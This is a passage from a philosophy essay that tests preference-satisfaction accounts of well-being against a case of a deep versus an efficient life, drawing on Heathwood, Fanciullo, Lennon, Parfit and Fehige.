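When Taylor calls the strong evaluator deeper, he means that she can say what kind of person she wants to be and why some ways of living are better than others, not that she feels more. A reserved judge might be deep in this sense and rarely feel strongly about anything, and someone constantly overcome by joy and grief might never examine her motives.

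Taylor's main claim is not about well-being either. According to *Human agents as strong evaluators*, he holds that strong evaluation is inescapable for persons, and that someone entirely without it would be in a pathological state. This yields an objection to preference accounts only if we add that people benefit more from satisfying worthier desires. Heathwood discusses objections of that kind, such as that someone who prefers Muzak to Mozart would be better off wanting, and getting, the better music.

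Adding that claim wouldn't help the deep life. Anna wants the same three things in both lives, so if we weighted them by their worth, the tie version would still be a tie. In the original version, the efficient Anna has everything the deep Anna has plus the council seat, so she stays ahead as long as the seat is worth anything.

Taylor's claim raises a doubt about the example. Anna, with her three desires and their strengths, looks very much like a simple weigher, and he might say that no healthy person is like that. We can suppose that she makes strong evaluations about courage and honesty, the same ones in both lives, without having any view about how her life should feel. But for most people, the question of what kind of person to be surely includes how to respond when a friend dies. Someone who judges her motives carefully and has no view about canvassing on the morning after the funeral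 would be unusual. So if Taylor is right, the charges of blindness and wrong ranking apply to few people.

### The reply that Anna loses nothing

The most direct reply to the objection is that Anna loses nothing by living without depth if she doesn't want it. We don't pity a man with no interest in opera for living far from an opera house. The reply also appeals to people who dislike paternalism. Heathwood imagines buying a vacuum-powered haircutting device after a late night of infomercials. If he is glad when it arrives and stays satisfied with it, he says, then having it is good for him, even though marketing created the desire. A contented Anna could likewise object when others tell her that her life lacks something.

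But "loss" is ambiguous. The efficient Anna doesn't *feel* a loss, yet people can lose things without noticing, such as an inheritance they never hear about. Most preference theorists think a desire can be frustrated without the person's knowledge, so they in particular shouldn't infer that Anna is missing nothing from the fact that she feels no loss. The reply therefore has to rest on the principle that nothing can be good for a person in itself unless she wants it. That principle is very close to the theory in dispute, so it needs independent support.

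Sumner's discussion of pain offers some support. He recalls that his leg muscles hurt badly after his first marathon, and says he would have felt cheated without the pain because it reminded him of what he had done. Some lobotomy patients report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. He concludes that how much a pain hurts is distinct from how much it matters to the person. If the same were true of emotions, the intensity of Anna's feelings would make no difference to her well-being unless she cared about them. But elation and grief aren't much like muscle pain. It is hard to imagine being elated and not liking it at all, and Sumner himself says that nobody can suffer without minding.

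### Railton's requirement

Philosophers who want a more general principle usually turn to Railton's requirement that a person's good connect with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He writes in *Facts and Values* (1986) that to suppose otherwise would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The requirement is much weaker than Railton's own theory of value, which holds that something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to desire it (as summarised by Zhuang (2025) in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*). Zhuang doubts that the theory can achieve all its goals, but someone can reject the theory and still accept the requirement.

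Whether the requirement helps Anna's defender depends on what kind of connection it demands. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* discusses Dale Dorsey's strict reading, on which a thing is good for someone only if she values that very thing. If this reading is correct, the reply succeeds, because Anna doesn't value depth.

Fanciullo thinks the strict reading is too demanding. Infants, dogs and cats probably can't value anything, but some things are obviously good for them. He also imagines someone who spends her life enjoying food, dancing, books and games but doesn't value the enjoyment. On the strict reading, her enjoyment isn't good for her, and a hedonist would have to rate her life no higher than one spent staring at a wall without emotion.

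The strict reading is risky for preference theorists too. On Heathwood's theory, what is good for Anna is the combination of wanting the boatyard and getting it, not the boatyard itself. She values the boatyard, but she may never have thought about the combination. A preference theorist who relies on the strict reading would do better to say that the boatyard itself is good for her.

Fanciullo proposes instead that a thing is good for someone only if having it involves some positive feeling in connection with it. One of his examples is a woman with a tedious job, a toxic family and a religion that shames her. She goes to her meetings, so something must motivate her, but it would be absurd to insist that the meetings are good for her in themselves. He compares her to Warren Quinn's imaginary man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about doing so. Fanciullo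 concludes that being motivated to do something isn't enough to make it good for a person.

On this reading the requirement no longer supports the reply, because depth could be good for Anna whether or not she wants it. Her deep feelings would probably meet the requirement, since her elation at the launch obviously involves positive feeling, and her grief may too if it includes love for her friend. The efficient life might not meet it. If Anna felt nothing about her three achievements in that life, none of them would be good for her and her 16 points would disappear. But she does feel a little, and for Fanciullo any interest, however slight, is enough. His requirement supports the objector if the efficient life contains no feeling, but it doesn't distinguish a little feeling from a lot, which is how Anna's lives differ as originally described.

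Hawkins asks instead *when* a person has to respond to a good. Once she has it and is aware of it, she must respond to it positively at that time or have some lasting positive attitude to it, but it needn't attract her beforehand. Hawkins describes Maria, who would thrive as a writer if she could get through the first excruciating years. Nothing about writing appeals to her yet, but persevering is a good choice because of what it will lead to. Depth might be like this for the efficient Anna, who has no interest in it now. If she would welcome it once she had it, her defender can't use Railton's requirement to deny that it would be good for her.

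This reading also causes trouble for the objector. Hawkins thinks that people always welcome pleasure to some degree while they feel it, even when they disapprove of it. Suppose that the deep Anna welcomes her elation. A preference theorist can call that a desire for the feeling, and Anna has this desire while it is being satisfied, as Heathwood's theory requires. The deep life then contains satisfied desires that the efficient life lacks, and premise 2 is false. If she doesn't welcome the elation, it fails Hawkins's test and isn't good for her. The objector can avoid this dilemma only by arguing that welcoming a feeling is different from wanting it. Hawkins gives that argument some support by counting feelings as well as evaluative attitudes among the positive responses, and by noting that most theorists think of desire as directed at what a person doesn't yet have.

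Even if welcoming a feeling counts as wanting it, the preference theorist gets only part of what he needs. If Anna's liking for her joys counts, her dislike of dread and grief must count too. Suppose her joys add 6 points to the deep life in the tie version and her sorrows take 6 away. Both lives score 16 again, although Anna feels far more in the deep one. To say that the deep life is still better for her, the objector must claim that even the grief was good for her in some way. On Hawkins's test, this could be true only if Anna responded positively to the grief itself, much as Sumner did to the pain in his legs, and then a preference theorist could say that she wanted it.

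## Preferences about experience itself

Anna is unusual in having no desires about how her life feels. Most of us would like to fall in love, to hear music that moves us and to mourn our friends properly, even if we got nothing else out of it, though it would take surveys to establish how many people want this and how much. The most common reply to the objection is therefore that a preference-satisfaction account can count these desires like any others, so that a life that feels the way someone wants it to feel is to that extent better for them.

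### Adding a desire for depth

Suppose again that Anna has a fourth desire, to feel her life deeply, and let *w* now stand for its strength. We can measure *w* as we measured the others, by what she would give up to satisfy the desire. If she is indifferent between feeling her life deeply and having the council seat, *w* is 3.

If she has this desire in both lives, the scores are again 10 + *w* and 16 − *w*, and the deep life is ahead when *w* is greater than 3. But someone who has felt little for years may stop wanting to feel more. If the desire fades early in the efficient life, nothing is deducted and that life scores 16. The deep life is then ahead only when *w* is greater than 6, so Anna would have to want depth more than she wants her grandparents' house. If *w* is 5, the deep life is ahead by 15 to 11 while the efficient Anna still wants depth, but the efficient life is ahead by 16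 to 15 once she no longer wants it. Her score rises by 5 because she has lost the desire, even though she feels as little as before and has achieved nothing more.

In intermediate cases, the desire for depth lasts for a fraction *f* of the efficient life. If a frustrated desire counts against her in proportion to how long she has it, that life scores 16 − *fw*, and the deep life is ahead when *w* is greater than 6/(1 + *f*). If the desire lasts for half her life, for example, *w* has to be greater than 4.

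These results depend on frustrated desires being bad for Anna. If they don't affect her well-being, as Kagan suspects, the deep life scores 13 + *w* and the efficient life scores 16 whether or not the desire fades, so *w* has to be greater than 3 for the deep life to score higher. Heathwood's comparison between someone who wants sun on a sunless day and someone who doesn't care supports treating frustrated desires as bad. But the efficient Anna goes from wanting depth to not caring about it, so the same comparison implies that losing the desire makes her better off.

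Heathwood tentatively prefers a view on which the basic bad is getting what one is averse to. This view also distinguishes wanting something from being averse to its absence. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* (Pallies 2022) similarly holds that attraction matters only positively for well-being and aversion only negatively. Anna might find depth attractive without being averse to a flat life, as someone might love the idea of living by the sea but be content inland. In that case, a life's flatness doesn't reduce her well-being, even though she wants depth. If she is also averse to flatness with strength *a*, but isn't averse to losing the election, the deep life scores 13 + *w* and the flat life 16 − *a*, so the deep life is ahead when *w* + *a* is more than 3.

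### Whose desires count

The reply tells us to count desires about experience, but when Anna would want different things in her two lives, it doesn't tell us which desires to use. If the desire for depth fades in the efficient life and frustration is bad for her, there are at least three possibilities:

| Desires used | Deep life | Efficient life | Deep life ahead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deep Anna's, for both lives | 10 + *w* | 16 − *w* | *w* > 3 |
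| Her own in each life | 10 + *w* | 16 | *w* > 6 |
| The efficient Anna's, for both lives | 10 | 16 | Never |

Heathwood's theory assesses each life by the desires the person has in it. He supports this with a case in which he has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before it. Playing rock and roll wouldn't benefit him, however many years he spent wanting it. So a desire counts only while the person has it.

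I find this convincing about the party and less so about Anna. The man who now likes easy listening can enjoy his party as much as he would have enjoyed the other one. The efficient Anna may have lost interest in feeling because she feels so little. In that case, her lack of interest is a poor reason to think the flatness does her no harm. A preference theorist could ask what she would want if better informed, but as Heathwood points out, a fully informed person can still change his mind about what he wants for its own sake.

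Parfit handled his choice between the party and *King Lear* by also counting the preferences he would have had if he had chosen the other evening. For Anna, that means judging both lives by both women's desires. If the two sets of desires have equal weight, the averages are 10 + *w*/2 for the deep life and 16 − *w*/2 for the efficient one, so *w* again has to be greater than 6 for the deep life to score higher. But the idea that people benefit from getting what they want doesn't imply that the weights should be equal.

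Philosophers disagree about how strongly cases like this count against desire theories. Van der Deijl and Brouwer argue that no desire theory gives a plausible account of well-being when people gain or lose desires. Barrett replies that a totalist theory, which adds up satisfactions and frustrations, avoids their objections. Even if Barrett is right, the total depends on which desires are included, and for any *w* between 3 and 6, the choice of desires determines which of Anna's lives is better.

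### Pleasure as wanting the present feeling

A preference theorist might try to do without a general desire for depth. Perhaps Anna wants each good feeling while she is having it, whatever she thinks about feeling in general. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is pleasant because the person having it wants it at the time.

His theory is a more precise version of Parfit's idea that pleasures are alike in being wanted. He defines a sensation as a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring. It is unpleasant if she wants, in the same way, for it not to be occurring.

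Heathwood needs each part of the definition to deal with a problem case. Someone cleaning a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting only as a sign that the alcohol is working, not for its own sake. Heathwood might long to taste Froot Loops, a cereal he loved as a child, then find them far too sweet and no longer want the taste once he has it. And someone might be smelling roses without realising it and wish he were smelling them. He gets no pleasure, because his wish isn't about the smell he actually has.

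If this theory is correct, a preference account that counts all intrinsic desires can't leave out pleasant sensations, because people want every pleasant sensation they have. Some of the deep Anna's elation presumably consists of such sensations, and she would want them even if she had no view about how her life should feel. The theory also puts pleasures and pains on one scale, since wanting a sensation and wanting to be rid of it are opposites.

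An objector could escape this conclusion by denying that anyone can want what she already has. Sumner holds that desires are always about the future. Heathwood replies with the example of a man who has left his dirty car out in the rain. When someone suggests he'd rather have it in the garage, he says he wants it right where it is, and this seems literally true. Heathwood adds that the dispute is largely about words. People can clearly be in favour of what they already have, and his theory needs only that attitude, whatever we call it.

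The direction of explanation is harder to defend. Most people would say that they want a pleasant sensation because it is pleasant, whereas Heathwood says that it is pleasant because they want it. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, calls this kind of theory backwards and argues that pleasures do have something in common, which is that they all feel good. Heathwood admits that intuition is against him but thinks the problem is minor. His theory implies that if Zoe hadn't wanted the taste of her peach, it wouldn't have been pleasant, and that isn't obviously false. He says his opponents have to treat pleasantness as either inexplicable or a kind of value. The objection that his theory is backwards is close to the charge that preference theories in general get the explanation wrong, so someone who accepts that charge is unlikely to accept his theory of pleasure.

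Even if we accept Heathwood's theory, it explains how pleasant the deep life is but not how deep it is. Sumner describes someone who is glad to have pins and needles because the feeling is interesting, though it isn't pleasant. Heathwood answers that this person can give a reason for wanting the sensation, so she wants something interesting and doesn't want the sensation for its own sake. The same test applies to someone who wants to grieve because grief is deep, or because it honours her friend. On Heathwood's theory, she wants depth, or to honour her friend, for its own sake, but she doesn't want the grief for its own sake. She can have that desire and also want the grief itself to stop.

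So the same months of grief can help satisfy Anna's general desire for depth and also count against her as unpleasant. If her joys and sorrows cancel out in the tie version, both lives score 16. If she also wants depth with a strength of 1, the deep life leads by 17 to 15, or by 17 to 16 if the desire fades in the efficient life. The preference theorist therefore still needs *w* to explain why depth matters.

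### The feeling, or the wanting and the feeling together

Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, distinguishes two views of what is good for Anna when she wants depth and gets it. On the object view, the depth itself is good for her. On the combo view, which Heathwood holds, the good thing is that she wants depth and has it. Anna gains *w* points on both views, and they can assign everyone the same level of well-being while differing on which things are good for her and why.

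Suppose Ronnie wants to dance. On the object view, dancing is good for him, and his wanting to dance explains why. On the combo view, the combination of wanting to dance and dancing is good for him. Van Weelden thinks the object view fits better with what Ronnie cares about, since he is probably thinking about the dancing, not his desire for it.

The object view partly answers the charge of wrong explanation because it implies, as people who value deep feeling believe, that the feeling itself is good for them. But it also implies that the feeling is good for them only because they want it, which the objector denies.

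A problem with the combo view is that it counts the combination of wanting the boatyard and getting it as good for Anna even if she doesn't care about the combination. Van Weelden argues that this makes the view a kind of objective list theory with one item on its list. A defender could say that the combination is good only if Anna also wants her desires to come true. But then the defender needs a third desire to explain why satisfying the second is good for her, and a fourth to explain the third. A reviewer of Van Weelden's paper asked why such a list should have only one item, and Anna's critic can ask the same. If one thing can be good for her whether or not she wants it, her not wanting depth isn't enough to show that depth can't be good for her too.

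Some philosophers argue for the combo view on the grounds that a thing's value in itself should depend only on what that thing is like. The combo view meets this condition because it counts the desire as part of the thing that has value. Van Weelden doubts that the condition applies to what is good for a particular person, since any such good has to be related to her somehow.

Choosing between the object view and the combo view doesn't settle whether fulfilling a desire is good for someone who no longer has it. Suppose Elon wants humans to colonise Mars, and they do so after he has stopped caring. The object view seems to imply that this is good for him, but its defenders can add that he must still want it when it happens. Defenders of the combo view can add the same condition or leave it out.

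### Fanciullo's day-long lives

In all these versions of the reply, a feeling is good or bad in itself for someone only if she has some desire about it. Fanciullo argues that this can't be right in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* (*Analysis*).

He begins with the feelings that desires cause. Wanting a delicious meal is a positive desire, which brings joy when you think you are about to get the meal and disappointment when you think you won't. Not wanting to miss a flight is an aversion, which brings anxiety or dread when you think you are going to miss it and relief when you think you'll catch it. These feelings depend on what you believe, so you can be relieved to reach the airport even if the plane has already left.

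He then imagines five lives that each last a day. The baseline is a day spent staring at a wall without any emotion. He compares it with four others, each containing nothing but one kind of feeling:

- Joy, such as the joy of soon getting pizza or of seeing one's team win.
- Dread, such as the dread of soon being covered in spiders.
- Disappointment, as when the pizza never arrives or the team loses.
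- Relief, as when a deadline moves back or one wakes up and realises it's the weekend.

Fanciullo judges the days of joy and relief better than the day at the wall, and the days of dread and disappointment worse. He relies only on his own intuitions for this, but I share them and expect most people would.

Fanciullo's main target is the view that the only thing good for us is getting what we positively desire and the only thing bad for us is getting what we are averse to. On this view, a day of disappointment can be bad for someone only if she is averse to being disappointed. But she will notice that she is disappointed, so she will believe that something she is averse to is happening. Fanciullo claims that this belief causes anxiety. So whenever disappointment is bad for someone, she should also feel anxious.

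He thinks this is wrong for two reasons. First, people who can't get the pizza they wanted are not normally anxious about being disappointed, yet the disappointment is still bad for them. Second, the anxiety would also be bad for them, and the theory can explain that only if they are also averse to the anxiety. This second aversion would cause more anxiety, which would require a third aversion, and so on without end. The same regress arises with relief, which can be good for someone only if she wants it, so noticing it should cause joy, which she would have to want in turn.

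The problem arises for any theory that accepts three claims:

1. Believing that one's desires are satisfied or frustrated causes joy or disappointment, and believing that one is getting or avoiding what one is averse to causes anxiety or relief.
2. These feelings are good or bad for us.
3. Whenever one of them is good or bad for someone, that is because she has a desire or aversion about it, separate from the one that caused it.

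Fanciullo finds the first two hard to deny and rejects the third. Heathwood's view that well-being depends on believing that one is getting what one wants wouldn't help, since a theory of that kind is also compatible with all three.

### Does every desire about a feeling cause another feeling?

The regress works only if the first claim is true of every desire about feelings. Fanciullo's own account makes this doubtful, because he says in a footnote that the feelings in question come from changes in how likely something seems. Ordering your favourite meal is delightful because a delicious meal has suddenly become much more likely. But someone who is disappointed all day knows it from the first minute, and nothing she learns afterwards makes her disappointment seem more likely. She might feel a little anxious at the start, though perhaps not if she saw the disappointment coming. Her aversion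 to it lasts all day, so a preference theorist can say that it is bad for her all day without supposing that she feels anything else.

Fanciullo might appeal to a broader account of how desires cause feelings. In *A treatise of humean nature*, Sinhababu says that a desire also causes displeasure when we vividly imagine its frustration. A disappointment someone actually feels is at least as vivid as an imagined one, so perhaps it keeps causing further displeasure. But this extends a claim about imagination, and the pizza example counts against it, because most people don't notice any second feeling.

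Heathwood could make two further replies. First, he reports that while writing he was pleased that the Red Sox had won the World Series, but had no pleasant sensations at the time. If he is right, someone can know that she has got what she wanted and feel nothing at that moment. Second, on his theory of pleasure, a sensation is unpleasant because the person is averse to it. The aversion doesn't have to cause a second sensation, just as enjoying the warmth of the sun doesn't require any feeling besides the warmth. If disappointment works the same way, the regress doesn't start.

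Fanciullo would object that disappointment seems bad for people even when we don't imagine any anxiety alongside it. It does, but we probably do imagine that they dislike being disappointed, which is all the preference theorist needs. To test the third claim, we would have to imagine someone who is disappointed all day and doesn't mind at all, as Sumner's lobotomy patients didn't mind their pain. I can't tell whether her day would be worse than a day at the wall, or whether she would really be disappointed.

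So I don't think the regress refutes the reply. Even if it did, that wouldn't show depth is good for Anna. The deep life contains elation at the launch, a winter of dread, presumably some relief when the yard stays open and, in the original version, disappointment about the election. Fanciullo's comparisons imply that some of these feelings are good for her and others bad, but they don't establish whether a life that mixes them is better than one with hardly any feeling.

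In a footnote, Fanciullo also suggests how a preference theorist might avoid the regress. Perhaps feeling joy just *is* seeing a positive desire as satisfied, and feeling relief is seeing that one has escaped something one is averse to. Disappointment would be the experience of not getting what one wants, and anxiety the experience of getting what one is averse to. Joy would then be good for Anna because it is the experience of getting what she wants, without her needing a further desire for the joy. A related idea appears in Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire*, which, according to a review, treats pleasure as representing a change in how far our desires are satisfied.

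This would change Anna's scores even if she had no desires about how her life feels. The deep Anna's elation would be her experience of getting the boatyard. The efficient Anna also knows that she has the boatyard, but feels little. If knowing is enough for the full 8 points, the elation adds nothing and the tie remains. If feeling is also required, the efficient Anna gets fewer than 8 points for the same boatyard, though she wanted it just as much. That would break the tie, but the strength of her desire would no longer be enough to determine how much she gains when it is satisfied.

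## Richer experience as a source of new desires

So far, Anna's elation and grief have counted only if she wanted them, or if feeling them was part of getting what she wanted. But experiences also change what people want. Someone moved by a piece of music may want to learn to play it, and someone who has understood a proof may want to find a better one. A preference theorist can therefore credit richer experience indirectly, because a person who perceives, thinks and feels more will have more things to want, and her life goes better if she gets them.

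### What thinking lets a person want

Lennon makes an argument of this kind about thought in *The Value of Cognitive Experience*. He imagines that you are at dinner with close friends and, halfway through the meal, lose all your cognitive experience, his term for what it is like to think, judge, wonder or understand. You still see your friends and taste the wine, but you no longer experience following the conversation or getting the jokes. Lennon thinks you are much worse off, though you still have some well-being because the wine tastes good.

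One explanation would be that cognitive experience is good in itself. Lennon rejects this by imagining two coma patients who cannot want anything or feel pleasure or pain. Sam's only experience is of random coloured items drifting past, and Kim's is of random numerals. Lennon judges that the colours do Sam no good, and sees no reason why the numerals should benefit Kim.

Lennon also appeals to lobotomy patients like those Sumner mentions, who have stopped worrying and brooding about their pain. They seem better off without those thoughts, so some cognitive experiences must be bad. This argument is weaker, because an opponent can say that the emotion made the worry bad and the thinking was harmless or even slightly good. Lennon replies that we can't fully separate the two, since nobody can fear global warming without being able to think about it, but that shows only that the fear depends on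 the thought.

According to Lennon, Kim has no conscious attitudes for or against anything, such as wanting it or being pleased by it. Thought matters because it gives those attitudes more objects. The senses are enough for enjoying the wine, but you need thought to be delighted that someone gave you the bottle to thank you for your teaching. You also need it to care about a friend for his own sake, because you have to recognise that he has beliefs and wishes of his own. Lennon makes similar claims about intellectual achievement, humour, the interpretation of art, and wonder or fear at the fact that one exists and will die. He says his account is compatible with all the leading theories of well-being but fits desire theories most naturally. If you can't want any of these things, there is a fairly low limit on how well your life can go.

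Lennon means this as a claim about how *many* things a person can want or enjoy. Some of them differ in kind from anything the senses provide, but they aren't necessarily worth more. A relaxing massage may do you more good than understanding a friend's dumb joke. The capacity to think also doesn't benefit anyone by itself. If a person and a pig get the same sensory pleasure and the person never takes any pleasure in thought, Lennon counts them as equally well off, and counts the pig as better off if the person is also suffering over the end of a long friendship.

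The dinner party example also depends on which desires count toward well-being. Lennon stipulates that you stay physically and functionally the same, so you would go on laughing at the jokes and making the same choices. A utility function based on those choices wouldn't change. He can say that you have lost desires only because he thinks the desires that count are conscious ones.

### Two new desires for Anna

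Anna thinks in both of her lives but lacks feeling in the efficient one, so Lennon's argument doesn't apply to her directly. Some desires are impossible without thought, whereas people can want to join a choir without ever having been moved by one. Still, strong feeling often leads people to new desires, and we can suppose that it does for Anna.

In the deep life, months of grief give her a desire of strength 4 to finish the dinghy her friend had half built, and the music at his funeral gives her a desire of strength 3 to sing in a choir. She does both. In the efficient life, she attends the same funeral and forms neither desire. The deep life still doesn't include the council seat, but if we add the new desires to its score, its total is 10 + 4 + 3 = 17, compared with 16 for the efficient life. Neither new desire is about how her life feels, so this result doesn't require her to want depth.

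She could easily lose her lead, because new desires can also be frustrated. If she finishes the dinghy but the choir turns her away, the deep life scores 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. If both plans fail, it scores 3.

Desire theorists disagree about whether the 7 points count toward the total even when both plans succeed. On a *proactive* account, gaining and satisfying a new desire makes a person better off. On a *reactive* account, she benefits only from getting what she already wants, so the deep life stays at 10.

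The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished the proactive and reactive accounts in 1989, in reply to Rawls's objection that desire-based utilitarians must be ready to drop their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction overall. Barry answered that Rawls was assuming the proactive account. He compared the reactive account to the view about population that we should make existing people happy but needn't care about creating happy people.

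The proactive account fits naturally with what Van Weelden calls the combo view, on which the good thing is the combination of wanting something and having it. On that view, two more such combinations look like two more benefits, whether or not Anna had any wish for them. The reactive account is closer to the idea that drew many people to desire theory, that a person's good depends on what she cares about.

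### The addict and the brand-new life

The obvious test for a proactive account is Parfit's addict, who craves a drug every morning and has an endless supply of it. Suppose someone makes the efficient Anna such an addict. Even if each morning's desire has a strength of only 1, satisfying it every day for a year adds 365 points to her 16. She would rather not be addicted, but if that wish has a strength of 8, frustrating it subtracts only 8. The account then implies that the addiction adds far more to her well-being than the boatyard, the house and the council seat together, although she gets no pleasure from the drug and spends the rest of each day as before.

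Parfit considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. He rejects this because someone in agony would also prefer not to have her intense desire for it to stop, and ignoring that desire would imply that the agony isn't bad for her. He instead answers with the whole-life version, whereas Heathwood doubts that the injections could be joyless.

Whichever of them is right, the drug case is a problem for anyone who hopes to credit the deep life in this way. The proactive account counts the dinghy and the choir in Anna's favour because she wants them and gets them, and it must count the drug for the same reason. A reactive theorist can say that creating the craving did her no good.

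Heathwood describes a less bizarre version of the problem. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. You would then get much more of what you wanted than you do now. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you. He also says that he would refuse the offer, and that this doesn't seem irrational, since it may be rational to choose something other than what is best for oneself.

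Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, suggests that such stories leave out some of the person's desires. He discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who can either take the last tests to become an astronaut or swallow a pill that replaces this ambition with an equally strong desire to be the pilot she already is. Either way, she would get what she wants, so a proactive theorist seems to have to say that her choice makes no difference. Yu replies that Faith probably also wants to keep the desires central to who she is, and not to have her mind altered artificially. The pill would frustrate these two further desires, so she has reason to refuse it.

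This helps with Faith, where the two options are otherwise equal and even a weak extra desire decides between them. It helps less with the addict, because enough satisfied cravings will outweigh any objection of fixed strength to having them.

### Education and cultivated taste

Reactive accounts do badly in more ordinary cases. Yu imagines someone who likes Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food, but would love it far more than Japanese food if he tried it. It seems obvious that he has some reason to try it for his own sake, even though he would strongly desire it only once he ate it. Yu also describes someone with no musical talent who wants to be a violinist. He would be poor and full of self-doubt if he tried, but would do well as an engineer if he came to want that. Yu thinks these examples show that Dorsey is wrong to hold that people have self-interested reasons to pursue only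 what they want independently of the choice they are making.

Education changes people's desires on a much larger scale. A six-year-old may not want to read the novels she will love at thirty. A reactive theorist can correctly point out that reading will help her get things she already wants, such as finding out how a story ends, but this leaves out most of what parents and teachers hope to give her. For an adult, the theorist could borrow Yu's strategy and say that she has a standing desire to find new things to care about. Many adults have this desire, but it is hard to believe that a young child must have it to benefit from her education.

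A further difficulty is that once Anna wants to sing, getting into the choir is surely good for her. A choirmaster who knows that she will want to join, and keeps a place free, seems to be doing her a favour even before she has thought of it. If satisfying the desire is good for her once she has it, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count when we compare the two lives as wholes.

A reactive theorist could answer that the score depends on who is evaluating the life. For someone who can still decide whether Anna leads the deep life, the new desires don't count, so that life scores 10. For the choirmaster, who has no say in whether she will want to sing, that desire does count. This avoids a contradiction, but it means there is no single answer to how good Anna's life is for her, even when we know everything that happens in it.

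The proactive account therefore seems better on education and the reactive account better on addiction. We could get both results by saying that some new desires are worth acquiring and others aren't. But if their worth depends on more than their strength and whether they are satisfied, this is no longer a pure preference-satisfaction account. If a theorist says that what novels are like makes learning to love them worth more than acquiring a craving, she has conceded much of the objection.

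### Wanting less

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference, so only avoiding frustration matters. In one of his examples, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. He doubts that we have done her a favour.

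Peter Singer compares a view of this kind to a ledger in which each new preference is a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt. This explains why the choirmaster helps Anna once it is settled that she will want to sing, since he saves her from a frustrated desire, and why giving her the desire was no benefit.

These are the scores if Anna finishes the dinghy and gets into the choir:

| What counts | Deep life, election lost | Deep life, election won | Efficient life |
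|---|---|---|---|
| New satisfied desires too (proactive) | 17 | 23 | 16 |
| Existing desires only (reactive) | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Frustrated desires only (Fehige) | −3 | 0 | 0 |

On Fehige's view, the two new desires can't improve the deep life, but they could make it worse. If each has a one in ten chance of frustration, they lower its expected score by 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. On the proactive account, the same two desires would raise it by 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. If Fehige is right, a person who feels little, and so finds few new things to want, is less at risk of frustration, and no life, however happy, can be better for someone than a life without desires.

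Fehige accepts that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having existed. Most people will take this as a reason to reject his view, and his claim goes well beyond the doubt about Kate and the tree. The proactive theorist can agree that the pill did nothing worth mentioning for Kate and explain that a wish about a distant tree is weak. He could not give that explanation if the pill made the wish overwhelming.

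### Counting desires and valuing depth

On the proactive account, the only one of the three that puts the deep life ahead, Anna's grief adds 7 points because it led to two satisfied desires with a combined strength of 7. If the efficient Anna took up crosswords and stamp collecting, wanted them with strengths of 4 and 3, and succeeded at both, her score would rise to 23 and she would be ahead again, even though she would feel no more than before.

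In a more extreme case, Parfit imagines that he could have either fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love, or an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the second life eventually comes out better, but Parfit thinks it would be worse for him.

Heathwood defends adding up the value of the years in a life. A life twice as long as a fifty-year life, with each year 95 per cent as good, is surely better. Doubling the length again and reducing the value of each year by another 5 per cent gives a better life still. After fourteen such steps, the life lasts 819,200 years, each a little less than half as good as a year of the original. Further steps eventually lead to the drab life, and since each life in the series is better than the one before, the drab life must be better than the fifty-year life.

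But Heathwood assumes that everything that makes a year good is an amount we can reduce by 5 per cent at a time, and someone who believes in qualitative differences may deny that. At some point in the series the person no longer loves anyone or understands anything difficult. A critic can say that losing the last of that love or understanding is worse than a small reduction, however many extra years come with the loss. The argument doesn't rule this out, because it relies on every step being small.

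An experience may also deepen without producing new desires. A man might play the same Bach prelude every evening from the age of thirty to seventy and find that it moves him more as he gets older. If he also comes to want his evenings at the piano more, a desire theorist can count the difference. But he may have wanted them just as much at the start and want nothing further now, in which case a desire theory gives those evenings the same score at seventy as at thirty.

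## Counting only felt desires

The man with the Bach prelude scored the same at seventy as at thirty because his score depended on what he would give up for his evenings at the piano. But those evenings may appeal to him far more at seventy, even if he would have refused to give them up at either age. Heathwood argues that this appeal is the only kind of desire strength that matters for well-being. On his theory, people benefit from getting what attracts them, while getting something they were merely disposed to pursue does them no good in itself.

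### Two senses of "want"

Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go for a walk, but a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He goes to see the man with a sinking heart, and later says that he didn't want to visit him at all. A listener might object that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted the visit more than the walk. Both seem right, so Heathwood infers that they are using "want" in different senses.

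The listener means behavioural desire, a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about. In this sense, nobody can voluntarily do what she doesn't want to do. How strongly a person wants something depends on her choices, including hypothetical ones. If she would pick one option out of five, she wants that one most, and her second strongest desire is for the one she would pick if the first were unavailable.

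Gosling is talking about felt desire. Someone who wants a walk in this sense finds it appealing, is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and tends to think of it with pleasure. People can do things they have no felt desire to do, and can refuse to do what they most desire in this sense. The strength of a felt desire is how much the thing appeals to the person.

Heathwood denies that a felt desire is just a behavioural one plus a warm sensation, because the feeling is part of how the person relates to what she wants. But he allows another description, suggested by David Hume's remark that passions don't influence the will in proportion to their "violence". Perhaps desire is a single kind of state with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its felt force, either of which can be zero. Gosling's desire to visit his acquaintance would then have a strong influence on his will and hardly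 any felt force. Heathwood thinks his argument works equally well on either description.

### Lois and the dinosaur

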